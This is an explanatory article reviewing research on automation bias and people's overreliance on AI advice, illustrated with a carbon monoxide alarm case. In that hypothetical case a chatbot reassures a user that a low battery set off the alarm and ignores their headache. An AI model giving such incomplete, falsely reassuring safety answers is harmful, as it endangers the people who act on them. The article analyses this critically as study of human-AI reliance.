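# Automation bias and overreliance on AI advice in consumer safety decisions

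## What automation bias is, and what counts as a consumer safety decision

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other information, including one's own correct judgement. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among pilots, whose computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults, and later researchers looked for it among people working in radiology, policing and recruitment. Chatbots now give similar advice to people outside work, such as a parent who asks whether a child's rash needs urgent care or a tenant who asks whether a smell from the boiler is dangerous. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to a question.

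A consumer safety decision is a choice that someone makes outside any professional role and that can lead to injury, illness or serious loss. Examples include whether to drive to hospital with a tight chest and whether to eat rice left out overnight. The definition covers a nurse's decisions about a sick child at home, but not the doses the nurse chooses on the ward.

### Omission and commission

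In their 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues originally defined the term as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as reading the computer's message and skipping the instruments. The study had pilots fly scenarios with faulty automation, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it.

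Commission errors can be common even among professionals. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier's group in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

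Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, provides a cleaner comparison. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six.

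The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. This complicates any advice to simply ignore the machine. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so they didn't follow it because they overrated it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

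The participants were students pressing buttons, with nobody's safety at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a frightened person at home would make such errors. The aid also gave information without being asked, whereas a chatbot answers a question that the user has framed. An omission error with a chatbot therefore takes a slightly different form, in which the user overlooks a danger because the answer did not mention it, possibly because the question didn't either.

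### Complacency, trust and contrary evidence

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, a failure to keep watch, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the automated one is neglected. They nevertheless thought the two overlapped enough to need a joint theory. The distinction is still useful for chatbot advice, because someone who asks a chatbot a single question is not keeping watch over anything. A homeowner who stops checking the boiler because a smart sensor monitors it is a better example of complacency.

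Jovchevski and colleagues add that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument agrees with it is therefore not showing automation bias. They separate a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person is aware of it and follows the system anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deference. The remedies presumably differ too, since a reminder to look at the gauge could help someone who never looked but offers little to someone who looked and still believed the computer.

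Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude rather than an act. The standard definition, from Lee and See (2004), is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust and reliance do not always match. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it came from an AI but still relied on it. A survey in which people express doubts about AI is therefore weak evidence that they will ignore its advice.

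### Overreliance and underreliance

Experiments mostly measure how often people accept advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Researchers measure them as the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of right answers that they reject. Overreliance is slightly broader than automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues use the term, because it includes people who had no other information to rely on.

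A study needs to report both rates. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 100 people a yes-or-no answer about a hazard, and the answer is right for 80 and wrong for 20. Suppose also that anyone who rejects the answer does the opposite.

| Version of the chatbot | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
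| Plain answer | 76 | 16 | 5% | 80% | 80 |
| Answer with a general warning | 38 | 8 | 52.5% | 40% | 50 |
| Answer with a useful check | 72 | 8 | 10% | 40% | 84 |

The general warning ("AI can make mistakes") and the useful check both halve overreliance. But the warning does so by making people accept half as many answers, right and wrong alike. They make 50 correct decisions with the warning, compared with 80 with the plain answer. The warning and the check would therefore look equally good in a study that reported only overreliance.

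When advice is reassuring, overreliance is the dangerous error and underreliance is merely wasteful. But when the right answer is "leave the house now", a person who rejects it is in danger. Experiments on safety advice should therefore separate reassuring answers from alarming ones as well. The number of people harmed also depends on how often current systems give harmful advice.

### What changes when the user is a consumer

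A pilot has trained on the aircraft, works from written procedures, usually sits beside a colleague and gets some feedback when things go wrong. Someone asking a chatbot about a symptom typically has none of these. A manual or government website may well contain a procedure, but the user has to know it exists. Feedback is the scarcest of the four. Someone who ignores a faint smell of gas on a chatbot's advice and wakes up feeling fine hasn't learned whether the advice was right, but will probably count it as a success.

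It isn't obvious that each of these gaps matters equally. In a second experiment Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator, alone or in pairs, and the second person made no difference to either kind of error. Training did make some. Students who had heard an explanation of omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, though they missed just as many unannounced events. So the missing colleague may cost a consumer less than one would guess, and the missing training more. (The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems at the time. A partner who is awake and has nothing else to do might be more use.)

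The broadest recent source on the causes of automation bias is Romeo and Conti's review of 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. The main causes are trust in the system and the complexity of the task, and heavy workload and time pressure add to the bias. People are also more likely to accept an answer when it is hard to check. Expertise in the subject partly protects against the bias. In one experiment with 27 radiologists, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. Knowledge of AI has a less regular effect. In an experiment with 9,000 participants, those who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge over-relied on it most, and those who knew a lot struck the best balance.

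On that account, the typical chatbot user is badly placed, with little medical or technical expertise, a passing familiarity with AI and no easy way to check. But this is an extrapolation. Most of the search terms behind the review included the word "professional", and although some of the experiments used students and paid online participants, hardly anyone in them was deciding about their own body or home. Romeo and Conti also conclude that risk is not a significant factor. It would be worrying if people took no more care when more was at stake, but the experiment they cite for this had 40 participants, who were monitoring a simulated system.

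Three of the 35 studies dispute that people defer to AI in general. Their participants showed ordinary confirmation bias, accepting advice that matched what they already thought and doubting the rest. Romeo and Conti answer that this cannot explain people who say they distrust the advice and follow it anyway. They may be right, but the objection has some force for consumer decisions in particular. A person who wants to go back to sleep already has a preferred answer, and if a chatbot gives that answer, its advice may seem to have caused a decision the user had already half made.

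### How many people ask

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About a quarter of adults used one daily, and 20% used one for medical advice. Sixty per cent said they read the AI summaries above search results, so many people see AI advice without seeking out a chatbot.

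A more detailed question produced a higher figure for health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 3,488 adults were asked in June whether they had used chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons, and 34% said yes to at least one. A quarter of all adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms. Fifteen per cent had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider, which is the item closest to a consumer safety decision. The detailed responses from Pew Research Center (2026) show 29% for that item, but on a narrower base than all adults. In an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, 85% of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes and 22% from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

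Of the people who used chatbots for health in the June survey, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings don't measure whether the information was correct, and a person whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured might well give it the highest rating. The published figures do not show how many people acted on an answer without asking anyone else, and neither list of uses covered household safety issues such as alarms or faulty products.

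### A carbon monoxide alarm at night

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. A carbon monoxide alarm sounds at two in the morning. The user opens a window and the alarm stops, but they have a slight headache. They ask a chatbot whether it is safe to go back to bed. It answers that the alarm's battery is probably low and does not mention the headache.

Carbon monoxide is a colourless, odourless gas that forms when fuel burns incompletely. According to the *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet*, the official guidance of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, it kills more than 200 people a year in the United States through consumer products such as heaters and generators, not counting cars. The fact sheet advises everyone to go outside immediately, call the emergency services from there, and stay out until the responders allow them back in. Nobody should look for the source. Headache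 is first on the list of early symptoms, and a person with symptoms should leave even if the alarm is silent, so the open window does not change the correct response.

Local advice varies for people who feel well. City of Madison's *Carbon Monoxide Alarms* tells residents without symptoms that they need not call 911 yet and should turn off gas appliances, open the windows and contact the gas company. Once anyone has flu-like symptoms, it tells them to evacuate at once and call 911. The right action therefore depends on a symptom such as a headache, which is easy to leave out of a typed question.

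The chatbot's answer is plausible, which is part of the problem. For 2023, *Carbon Monoxide*, from the US National Fire Protection Association, lists 82,245 carbon monoxide incidents that needed a fire department, 79,051 alarm malfunctions and 79,286 activations where crews found no gas. Roughly two in three of these events involved no carbon monoxide. But the user also has evidence about this particular alarm. Opening a window should not revive a weak battery, whereas fresh air would dilute gas around the sensor, and the headache also points to gas. Even if the chance of carbon monoxide were only one in three, waiting outside for an hour would be a small inconvenience.

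Four short beeps every five seconds mean that a carbon monoxide alarm has detected gas, according to City of Charleston's *Carbon Monoxide*, and some models have a separate light for the battery. The test button is less useful than it seems because, according to CPSC, it checks the circuitry, not the sensor's accuracy.

The user makes a commission error by going back to bed because of the battery explanation, and an omission error by disregarding the headache because the answer did not mention it. In the weak form of automation bias, the user never connects the headache with the alarm; in the strong form, the user makes the connection and briefly worries, but then defers to the chatbot. Feedback may not correct the user in either case, because people, even physicians, can mistake mild poisoning for flu. Heavier exposure causes mental confusion, so the user may become less able to judge the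 answer the longer they stay indoors weighing it.

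## How people weigh advice against their own judgement

The person who goes back to bed because a chatbot blamed the alarm's battery has relied entirely on that explanation and ignored the headache. People usually shift only part of the way towards advice, and psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring how far.

### First estimate, advice, final estimate

Psychologists study how people use advice with a method called the judge-advisor system, in which the judge decides on an answer and the advisor only supplies an opinion. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with 30 undergraduates. Each student first answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The students then saw each question again, alongside their own earlier answer and an advisor's answer, which a computer had drawn at random from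 50 earlier students' estimates. For their final answer, they could keep the first one or change it. Each final answer with a better than average accuracy score earned a small bonus, which gave the students a reason to use the advice well. They did not learn the correct dates during the experiment.

The weight of advice expresses the student's shift as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

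weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 80 and settles on 70. They have moved 30 out of a possible 40, so the weight they gave the advice is 30/40, or 0.75. Staying at 40 would give a weight of 0, and moving to 80 would give 1. The formula doesn't work if the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It also gives strange values when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, but this is rare. In Yaniv's study, over 95% of final answers fell between the first estimate and the advice.

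A high weight isn't a mistake in itself, because the weight measures only how much someone relied on the advice. Whether that was too much or too little depends on the true value. The person in the example who stopped at 70 should have moved further if the true value is 80, and not at all if it is 40. The weight also can't be calculated for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave the house because of a gas smell, so experiments on these count how often people follow the advice.

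### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, a little below the usual result, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people in such experiments typically move 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, and lose accuracy by not moving further.

Giving advice too little weight loses accuracy because averaging two answers lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In Yaniv's sample question about the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, the student has answered 1905 and the advisor 1830. Splitting the difference gives an answer less than two years out, while moving 27% of the way towards the advisor's answer gives 1885, which is 16 years out. The errors don't cancel when both people err in the same direction. Had the advisor said 1889, the midpoint would be 1897, which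 is 28 years out, compared with 20 for the advisor and 36 for the student. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whom to believe would also be 28 years out on average. Averaging therefore never does worse than the coin does on average, and it does better whenever the truth lies between the two answers. To do better than averaging, the student has to be good at telling whose answer is closer.

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mostly either choose between their own estimate and another person's or average the two. Averaging was the more effective strategy. A mean weight on advice of 0.27 therefore need not mean that anyone moved about a quarter of the way towards the advice. A group that mostly ignores the advice, sometimes averages and occasionally adopts it outright can produce the same figure.

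Yaniv attributes the discounting to the fact that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advisor's, so their own looks better supported. Two of his results fit this explanation. Students who knew more about the subject, and so presumably had more reasons for their answers, discounted the advice more heavily. Students also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. A person who thinks a town is 10 miles away may adjust a little on hearing 15, but on hearing 80 will wonder whether the advisor has made a mistake.

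If this explanation is right, people should discount a chatbot's advice less than an anonymous student's, because a chatbot generally gives reasons for its conclusions, and someone asking about a rash or a boiler may have few reasons of their own to weigh against them. Yaniv's experiments did not test this, and the point about having few reasons applies only to people who come to the chatbot without a view. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel call a person's own opinion one of the main obstacles to using other people's opinions well, and suggest that people could do better by setting it aside.

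That is good advice for their task, guessing the calories in food, but it's riskier when the other opinion may be badly wrong or self-interested. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter on advice-taking, defends discounting advice because participants in laboratory experiments also live in a world where too much trust can do them great harm. The habit may therefore be reasonable even if it loses them a few shekels in a quiz.

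### Appreciation before an error, aversion after one

Studies that replace the human advisor with a computer have produced two findings that seem to conflict. Logg and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice if they think it comes from an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and estimated again. Half of them read that the figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true. The weight of advice was 0.30 when the figure was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm.

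People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people on less mathematical questions. The weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people when participants predicted the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to forecast the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to prefer the human advice.

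However, people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it far too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. An average of 314 estimates should almost entirely replace a participant's own guess, but participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the one person's.

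Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information. In a practice round of 15 students, some participants saw their own predictions, the model's, or both, with the true result shown after each student. A control group saw none of this. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's predictions and $1.38 from their own.

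Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model outperform the human, but this group was among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, while people's confidence in themselves hardly changed after they saw their own, larger errors. The model was working properly, but the outcomes were hard to forecast and participants saw all of its errors.

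Logg and colleagues' results can be reconciled with Dietvorst's. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and that Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't either, also preferred the model or were indifferent. Using one of Dietvorst's forecasting tasks without a practice round, they found that 88% of people chose an algorithm over another participant's estimate and 66% chose it over their own. So people lean towards the algorithm at first, though less strongly when the alternative is their own judgement, and turn against it once they have seen it make mistakes.

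Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors within seconds, but people who take safety advice from a chatbot seldom get such feedback. They are probably more like the participants studied by Logg and colleagues, who had not seen the advice fail. Seeing an error would not necessarily help, since Dietvorst's participants responded by abandoning the model even though it was the more accurate source.

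People may discount advice even when it has no record of mistakes. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of personal finance decisions with advice that was always appropriate and no feedback. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance still accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly reconciling it with one's own opinion. Confidence in one's own expertise also mattered in Logg's work, in which seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to any advice, human or algorithmic. With an algorithm's help, they made worse forecasts than members of the public did.

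Whether people favour AI or human advice also depends on the question. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies (with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan), explains the mixed results by two conditions. Jackson Lu, a co-author of the meta-analysis, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment. Otherwise, they favour the human. A question about what four beeps mean would presumably meet both conditions, while a question about one's own chest pain might fail the second.

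But most of these studies asked which of two sources people preferred. At two in the morning, the choice is more often between a chatbot and nobody, and a person who would rather have a doctor may still act on what the chatbot says. The wording of an experiment can also change its result. Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023), in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, cite work by Hou and Jung in which describing the human and the algorithm differently reversed people's preference between them. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch concludes that neither aversion nor appreciation adequately describes people's behaviour, because they underuse some good systems and over-rely on some poor ones.

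### Following advice against one's own assessment

In the most worrying result for safety decisions, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it. People showed the strong form of automation bias, following the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment.

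The experiment used a trust game that Schreck and colleagues had described the year before. One player receives some money and either keeps it or hands all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple the money handed over, and the partner then keeps everything or gives half back. Handing over $10 therefore returns either $15 or nothing, so a player who cares only about money should do it if the chance of repayment is better than two in three. Players can see how the partner behaved in earlier rounds. In one round they also get a recommendation, which they believe comes from an AI or from an expert. A control group plays without advice, to show how people respond to the partner's record alone.

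Advice to hand money to a partner is clearly bad if the partner's record shows that they usually keep it. Klingbeil and colleagues found that following such advice often left the player worse off and harmed other people too. Similarly, a parent who accepts a false all-clear about an alarm is also deciding for the children asleep upstairs. But a player could not check what the partner was about to do, whereas a person with a headache can at least step outside and see whether it clears.

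One attempt to repeat the finding failed, but it is weak evidence. In a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) used a simplified version of the game and found that people followed ChatGPT no more often than they followed another participant. The sample was 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, and Voorter had calculated that at least 104 were needed.

A larger experiment also found no effect of the AI label. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 images of faces, half real and half synthetic, and asked which were which. Each face appeared beside a prediction said to come from either an AI or humans. Participants did not know that exactly half the predictions were right. With the AI label, people agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.9 of the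 40 wrong ones. With the human label, they agreed with 30.2 and 16.7, and these differences could easily have arisen by chance.

Pearson and colleagues take the gap between 30 and 17 as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful and disregarding it when it was not. That reading is too generous. People can classify about 67% of such faces correctly with no guidance at all, so they would agree with roughly 27 of the 40 correct predictions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones without reading any of them. The guidance seems to have moved them by about four faces in each direction. Participants' own accounts of how much they used it point the same way:

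| Said they used the guidance | Correct guidance followed (of 40) | Wrong guidance followed (of 40) | Faces classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62% |
| Sometimes | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67% |
| Never | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70% |

People who said they never used the guidance agreed with it when it was right just as often as people who said they always used it. The regular users differed only in following its mistakes more often, though they may also have been worse at the task to begin with and relied on the guidance for that reason. None of these self-reports was very exact. Someone who always followed the guidance would have agreed with all 80 predictions, but the people who said they always used it agreed with about 50.

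Among people whose guidance was labelled as AI, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people had no such effect when the guidance was labelled as human. So although the label made no difference on average, people who favour AI may be easier to mislead with advice labelled as AI.

It isn't clear why Klingbeil found an effect of the label and Pearson did not. It may be because Pearson's participants could look at the face and form a view, while the players in the trust game had to predict a stranger's decision. Safety questions can be of either kind, since a user can see whether a cable is frayed but not whether a lump is harmless. Neither experiment put anyone at risk, and Pearson's participants received £5 regardless of how well they did, so they had little reason to think hard about a doubtful prediction.

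### When a check is worth its cost

None of this makes accepting advice a mistake. People accept most of what they know from others without checking it, and a person who verified every answer would get little done. Whether a particular answer deserves a check depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- *H*, the harm that follows from acting on a wrong answer
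- *c*, the cost of checking, including time and trouble

*H* and *c* have to be in the same unit, and money is the most convenient. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked faces an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Someone who checks pays *c* for certain, and then suffers the harm only if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which has a probability of *p* × (1 − *d*). Checking is the better choice when

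*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* < *p* × *H*

and subtracting the second term from both sides leaves

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a chatbot's answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer would cause $50,000 of harm (*H*). A phone call that takes $5 worth of time (*c*) would catch four errors in five (*d* = 0.8). The expected benefit of calling is 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $800, which is 160 times the cost of the call. The break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *H*), which is 5 / 40,000, or 1 in 8,000. Skipping the call makes sense only if the chatbot is wrong less often than that on questions of this kind.

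An adviser who is right 98% of the time deserves a lot of trust, and the rule is consistent with that. Suppose a person asks a chatbot 1,000 questions over a few years. A wrong answer costs $40 on 990 of them, perhaps for a ruined shirt or a wasted trip, and $50,000 on the other ten. The chatbot is wrong 2% of the time on both kinds of question, the person's own guesses would be wrong 10% of the time, and checks cost and catch as much as before.

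| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on own guesses | $0 | $53,960 | $53,960 |
| Accept every answer | $0 | $10,792 | $10,792 |
| Check every answer | $5,000 | $2,158 | $7,158 |
| Check only the ten serious answers | $50 | $2,792 | $2,842 |

Accepting every answer is far better than guessing, so the person is right to trust the chatbot on average. But $10,000 of the $10,792 in expected harm comes from ten serious questions out of a thousand. Checking those ten answers by phone would remove most of the harm, while checking the other 990 would cost more than it saved. The chatbot's reputation for being right 98% of the time is based on all questions equally, so it gives almost no information about whether to check the serious ones.

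The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a check wrongly contradicts a correct answer and someone goes to an emergency department unnecessarily. If that happened on one check in ten and wasted $200 each time, it would add about $20 to the average cost of a check, and the break-even error rate would rise from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 1,600. The conclusion would still hold by a wide margin in this case, but it might not for a minor rash.

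A larger difficulty is that people have to estimate these quantities themselves, and the answer they are assessing can distort their estimates. Once a chatbot has attributed an alarm to a low battery, the harm at stake seems to be a night's lost sleep. But *H* should be the harm that would follow if the reassurance were wrong, which the user can judge better before reading it. *p* should be the chance of error on this question, with this evidence. The chatbot's general record is a reasonable starting point, but a headache that began around the time the alarm sounded should raise *p* sharply.

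A check that cannot catch the error has no value, even if it is easy and the potential harm is large. For example, pressing the test button on a carbon monoxide alarm takes almost no effort, but as a check for gas its *d* is close to zero because the button does not test the sensor.

Taking the precaution is sometimes better than relying on a check. With the figures above, someone who makes the call and stays in the house if it turns up nothing still faces an expected loss of $205, which is $5 for the call plus $200 in expected harm that the call would miss. If they value avoiding the cold and inconvenience of an hour outside at less than $205, it is better to go out first and call from there. The same applies when the chatbot's answer is alarming, because checking an instruction to leave the house while still inside adds the danger of delay to *c*.

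## What happens to doubt when an answer is available

People only consider checking an answer if they have some doubt about it. Doubt is also useful in itself, because someone who admits they do not know whether there is carbon monoxide in the house already has a good reason to go outside. Psychologists say that a person suspends judgement when they decline to answer or decide because they do not know enough. Recent experiments suggest that people do this far less once an AI has given them an answer, even a bad one.

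### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, put six questions about small visual details in films to 3,132 people over five experiments. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some also had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong. The researchers had chosen details that people seldom describe online so that the model would give made-up answers. When asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the model answered at different times with a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the film has a sea monster or griffin.

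The wrong answers were included deliberately, because if the AI had usually been right, people would have been sensible to follow it, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would have meant little.

In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used three stored answers for each question. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside every question. Some participants in the second, third and fourth experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

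| Study | How the advice appeared | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | On request | Yes, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
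| 4 | Unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Unasked | Yes, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Averaged over the three unpaid groups in studies 2 to 4, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and 44.7% wrong, and declined the rest. With AI they got 9.2% right and 89.4% wrong, doubling the share of wrong answers. Most of the increase came from questions people would otherwise have declined, but about 18 percentage points came from questions they would have got right, so some people evidently gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

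Most of the unpaid participants with AI seem to have copied its answers. Two of the 18 stored answers happened to count as correct (a green turtle and a white uniform), so someone who copied every answer would score about 11%, or about 6% if the coders rejected the uniform because of the dark blue trim the AI had added. These participants scored between 7% and 11%.

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI or payment and 75.9 with AI, although only one answer in ten was correct with AI. The confidence question may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI declined to answer less often in this study than in any other.

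Payment helped a little. It reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice, from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in study 3, and those with access to AI gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline questions, but found no sign of this. In study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. In study 2, where participants read about the payment only once, at the start, it made no clear difference to how often they declined.

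Even the paid participants would have done better on average by declining all six questions, which would have cost them nothing. At their average rates, someone with AI would have lost about 38 cents, and someone without it about 5 cents.

The coders counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so a participant could have serious doubts and still not count as suspending judgement in these percentages. Participants in the unpaid groups also lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to leave a box empty when they could fill it with the AI's suggestion. The confidence ratings are harder to explain in these ways, because someone who was only filling in the box had no need to claim to be 76% sure.

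### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. They don't consider surrender always irrational, because it may be reasonable to defer to a system that is better than the user at a task.

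Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles from an established test of reasoning, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

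In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table shows how often they then followed its answer in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No time limit, payment or feedback | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
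| 3 | No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3 | Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Accounts of this research give either about 80% or 73% as the share of wrong answers people followed, and both figures are correct. The first comes from experiment 1 alone, as Shaw explains in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The second, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including the people in experiment 3 who had payment and feedback and followed far fewer wrong answers. Both figures leave out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. In experiment 1, on puzzles where the chat would be wrong, people opened it 52.8% of the time, so they followed a wrong answer about 42% of the time.

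Either figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would count as surrendering, though the chatbot hadn't changed their answer. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so they can't separate these people from those who changed their minds. The accuracy figures are a better guide to the harm. Participants with access to the chatbot got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 14 points lower than participants without it.

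People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. In Experiment 3, participants reported their confidence after each puzzle, and their reports showed no difference between puzzles the chatbot got right and puzzles it got wrong.

A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles, with or without a chatbot, but did not clearly change how well they told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. The limit also made rejecting a wrong answer less useful. In the pooled data, people under time pressure replaced 6.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the right answer and 13.8% with another wrong one.

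Payment combined with feedback had the largest effect. Participants in this group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, turned against a good model altogether once they had seen its errors. The results may differ because a careful person can work out the answer to a puzzle, whereas Dietvorst's participants could not reliably tell which of the model's forecasts were wrong.

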